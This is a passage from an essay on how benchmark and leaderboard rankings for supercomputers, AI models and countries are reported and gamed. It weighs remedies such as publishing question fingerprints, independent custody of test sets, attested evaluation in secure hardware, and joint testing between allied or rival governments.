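The HPL ranking has lost very little prestige to HPCG and the Green500. When Xinhua reported the November 2026 results, the headline and opening paragraph were about the HPL ranking. HPCG got one sentence, and the Green500 got none. Japan's Fugaku led HPCG for more than two years after Frontier overtook it on HPL in June 2022, but people called Frontier the world's fastest computer.

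Global Times is a partial exception. It put both results in its headline, and Ma reported that LineShine "leads two global benchmarks". But LineShine happened to lead both, so the extra benchmark gave a patriotic newspaper more good news and did little to correct its account.

The HPL benchmark has a record going back to 1993, readers understand "fastest" without explanation, and the TOP500 still sorts its main list by HPL. The default order may matter most, since a journalist in a hurry reports the top row. Arena used to let models share a rank if the votes could not separate them. It now gives every model its own rank and indicates ties through a rank spread beside it. Phoenix told its readers that gaps within the margin of error counted as ties, but then reported that GLM-5.3 had fallen five places to twentieth. Only seven points separated twelfth place from twentieth, and GLM-5.3's margin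 of error was seven points.

This suggests that a warning or a better number beside a rank has little effect while the rank remains. The publisher would have to remove the ranks, list the models in each group alphabetically, and accept less newspaper coverage. The World Bank has tried something similar. According to Asia Times, the Bank launched Business Ready, a successor to Doing Business, in October 2024. The World Bank's *General Methodology* promises public detailed data, clear approval procedures and results that others can replicate. The 2025 edition of Business Ready reports scores by topic and by three broad "pillars".

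Business magazines wanted a ranking anyway. Site Selection's *New World Bank 'Business Ready' Rankings Offer a More Transparent Version* puts Singapore at the top of "the new Business Ready rankings". Still, prime ministers no longer have a single official rank to adopt as a target, which is probably an improvement.

### Private tests that outsiders can check

Developers can train on a benchmark's questions if they are public, but outsiders can't check the scores if they are private, as with CAISI's PortBench. Testers can reduce this second problem without new technology by publishing a digital fingerprint of the question set before the test, and the questions themselves after retiring them. Anyone could then confirm that the questions had not changed. Publishing the questions wouldn't work if they were about making weapons or breaking into computers. For those, Canada's AI safety institute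 recommends explaining the purpose and method but withholding the dangerous material, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls "selective disclosure".

Researchers and governments have proposed stronger remedies, which had reached very different stages by late 2026:

| Remedy | What it fixes | Whom readers still have to trust | Progress by late 2026 |
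|---|---|---|---|
| An independent body keeps the questions | Training on the test | That body | Regular use, as with ARC-AGI-2 |
| Attested evaluation in secure hardware | Doubt about which model got which score | The hardware's maker | A prototype with a small model |
| Joint testing by allied governments | Reliance on one government's word | The allies | Exercises since 2025 and the British-American test of Kimi K3 |
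| Joint testing by rival governments | Suspicion that either side rigged the test | Neither side alone | None known |

Independent custody of test questions works better for open-weight models than for closed ones. A tester can download an open-weight Chinese model and run it without showing anyone the questions. To test a closed American model, the tester normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Even if the developer promises not to keep them, each round of testing exposes more of the questions, which could favour closed models over the years.

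Attested evaluation is meant to remove that need for trust. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't see inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a version that works like this:

1. The tester and a regulator agree on the questions and the marking program.
2. The sealed area starts up and produces a signed statement of exactly what software it is running.
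3. The developer and the tester check the statement. Then the developer sends in the encrypted model and the tester sends in the encrypted questions, so neither sees the other's secret.
4. The marking program runs and lets out only the final score.
5. The system publishes a signed record that ties the score to fingerprints of the model, the program and the questions.

If a leaderboard records a fingerprint of each model it tests, customers can later check that the model they are using is the one that earned the score. This check would have immediately shown that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Arena was not the one people could download. A developer could still run 27 versions and publicise one, unless the rules required a public record of every run.

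Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on a graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The researchers had to compress the model to make it fit, which probably explains most of the drop in its MMLU score from 58.9% to 51.4%. They expect that graphics processors with secure features could cut the extra cost to around fivefold, but the hardware they considered couldn't spread one model over several such chips, as the largest models require. CAISI's network attack test on Kimi K3 allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, far more than the prototype could handle.

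Trust in the hardware is the harder problem between rival countries. The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud, and a Chinese laboratory would have reason not to send its unreleased model there. Running the same test on both American and Chinese hardware would let each side trust the result from its own machine. But the paper points out that this would also double the chances of a leak, because a flaw in either system could expose the model and the questions.

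Only friendly governments have tested models together. Singapore, Japan and Britain led a NAAIMES exercise on whether models follow safety rules in different languages (*Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, February 2025) and another on AI agents that covered data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity (*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, July 2025). The purpose was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. China is not a member of NAAIMES. In February 2026 CAISI said that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there, while also supporting rigorous measurement, and a Chinese official could reasonably cite that statement as a reason not to join.

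In 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each to settle a dispute about how to estimate the size of the other side's tests. An AI equivalent could have each country write half the questions and run all of them on both countries' models. If the American and Chinese halves ranked the models in the same order, neither side could easily blame the other's questions for the result. Different rankings would also be informative. The obstacle is more political than technical, since each government would have to let the other examine a model it may consider a strategic asset.

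### What no design can prevent

NAAIMES's guidance does not cover how to interpret results. That is understandable for a testing manual, but most misuse happens when people interpret results. A tester can report that one company's model is tied with another's, and a newspaper can still write that China has caught up. More accurate scores would not have changed David Sacks's case against regulation.

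A metric also cannot cover systems that their owners keep off the list, such as China's exascale machines or the strongest models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Listing the known absences would at least keep readers from mistaking a leaderboard for a complete count.

Even accurate metrics can be a problem, since in some race models developers take less care once they know they are close together. A tester who found two rivals almost level on a dangerous ability might do more good by telling their governments privately than by publishing the result. But private reporting would be hard to reconcile with the openness that makes a test trustworthy, and it would leave voters knowing less than officials.

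Tied groups would also become targets. A ministry that could no longer pay for tenth place could pay for a place in group A instead. The easiest way to get one might be to enter a new model and stop collecting votes early, while the margin of error is still wide enough to put the model in that group.
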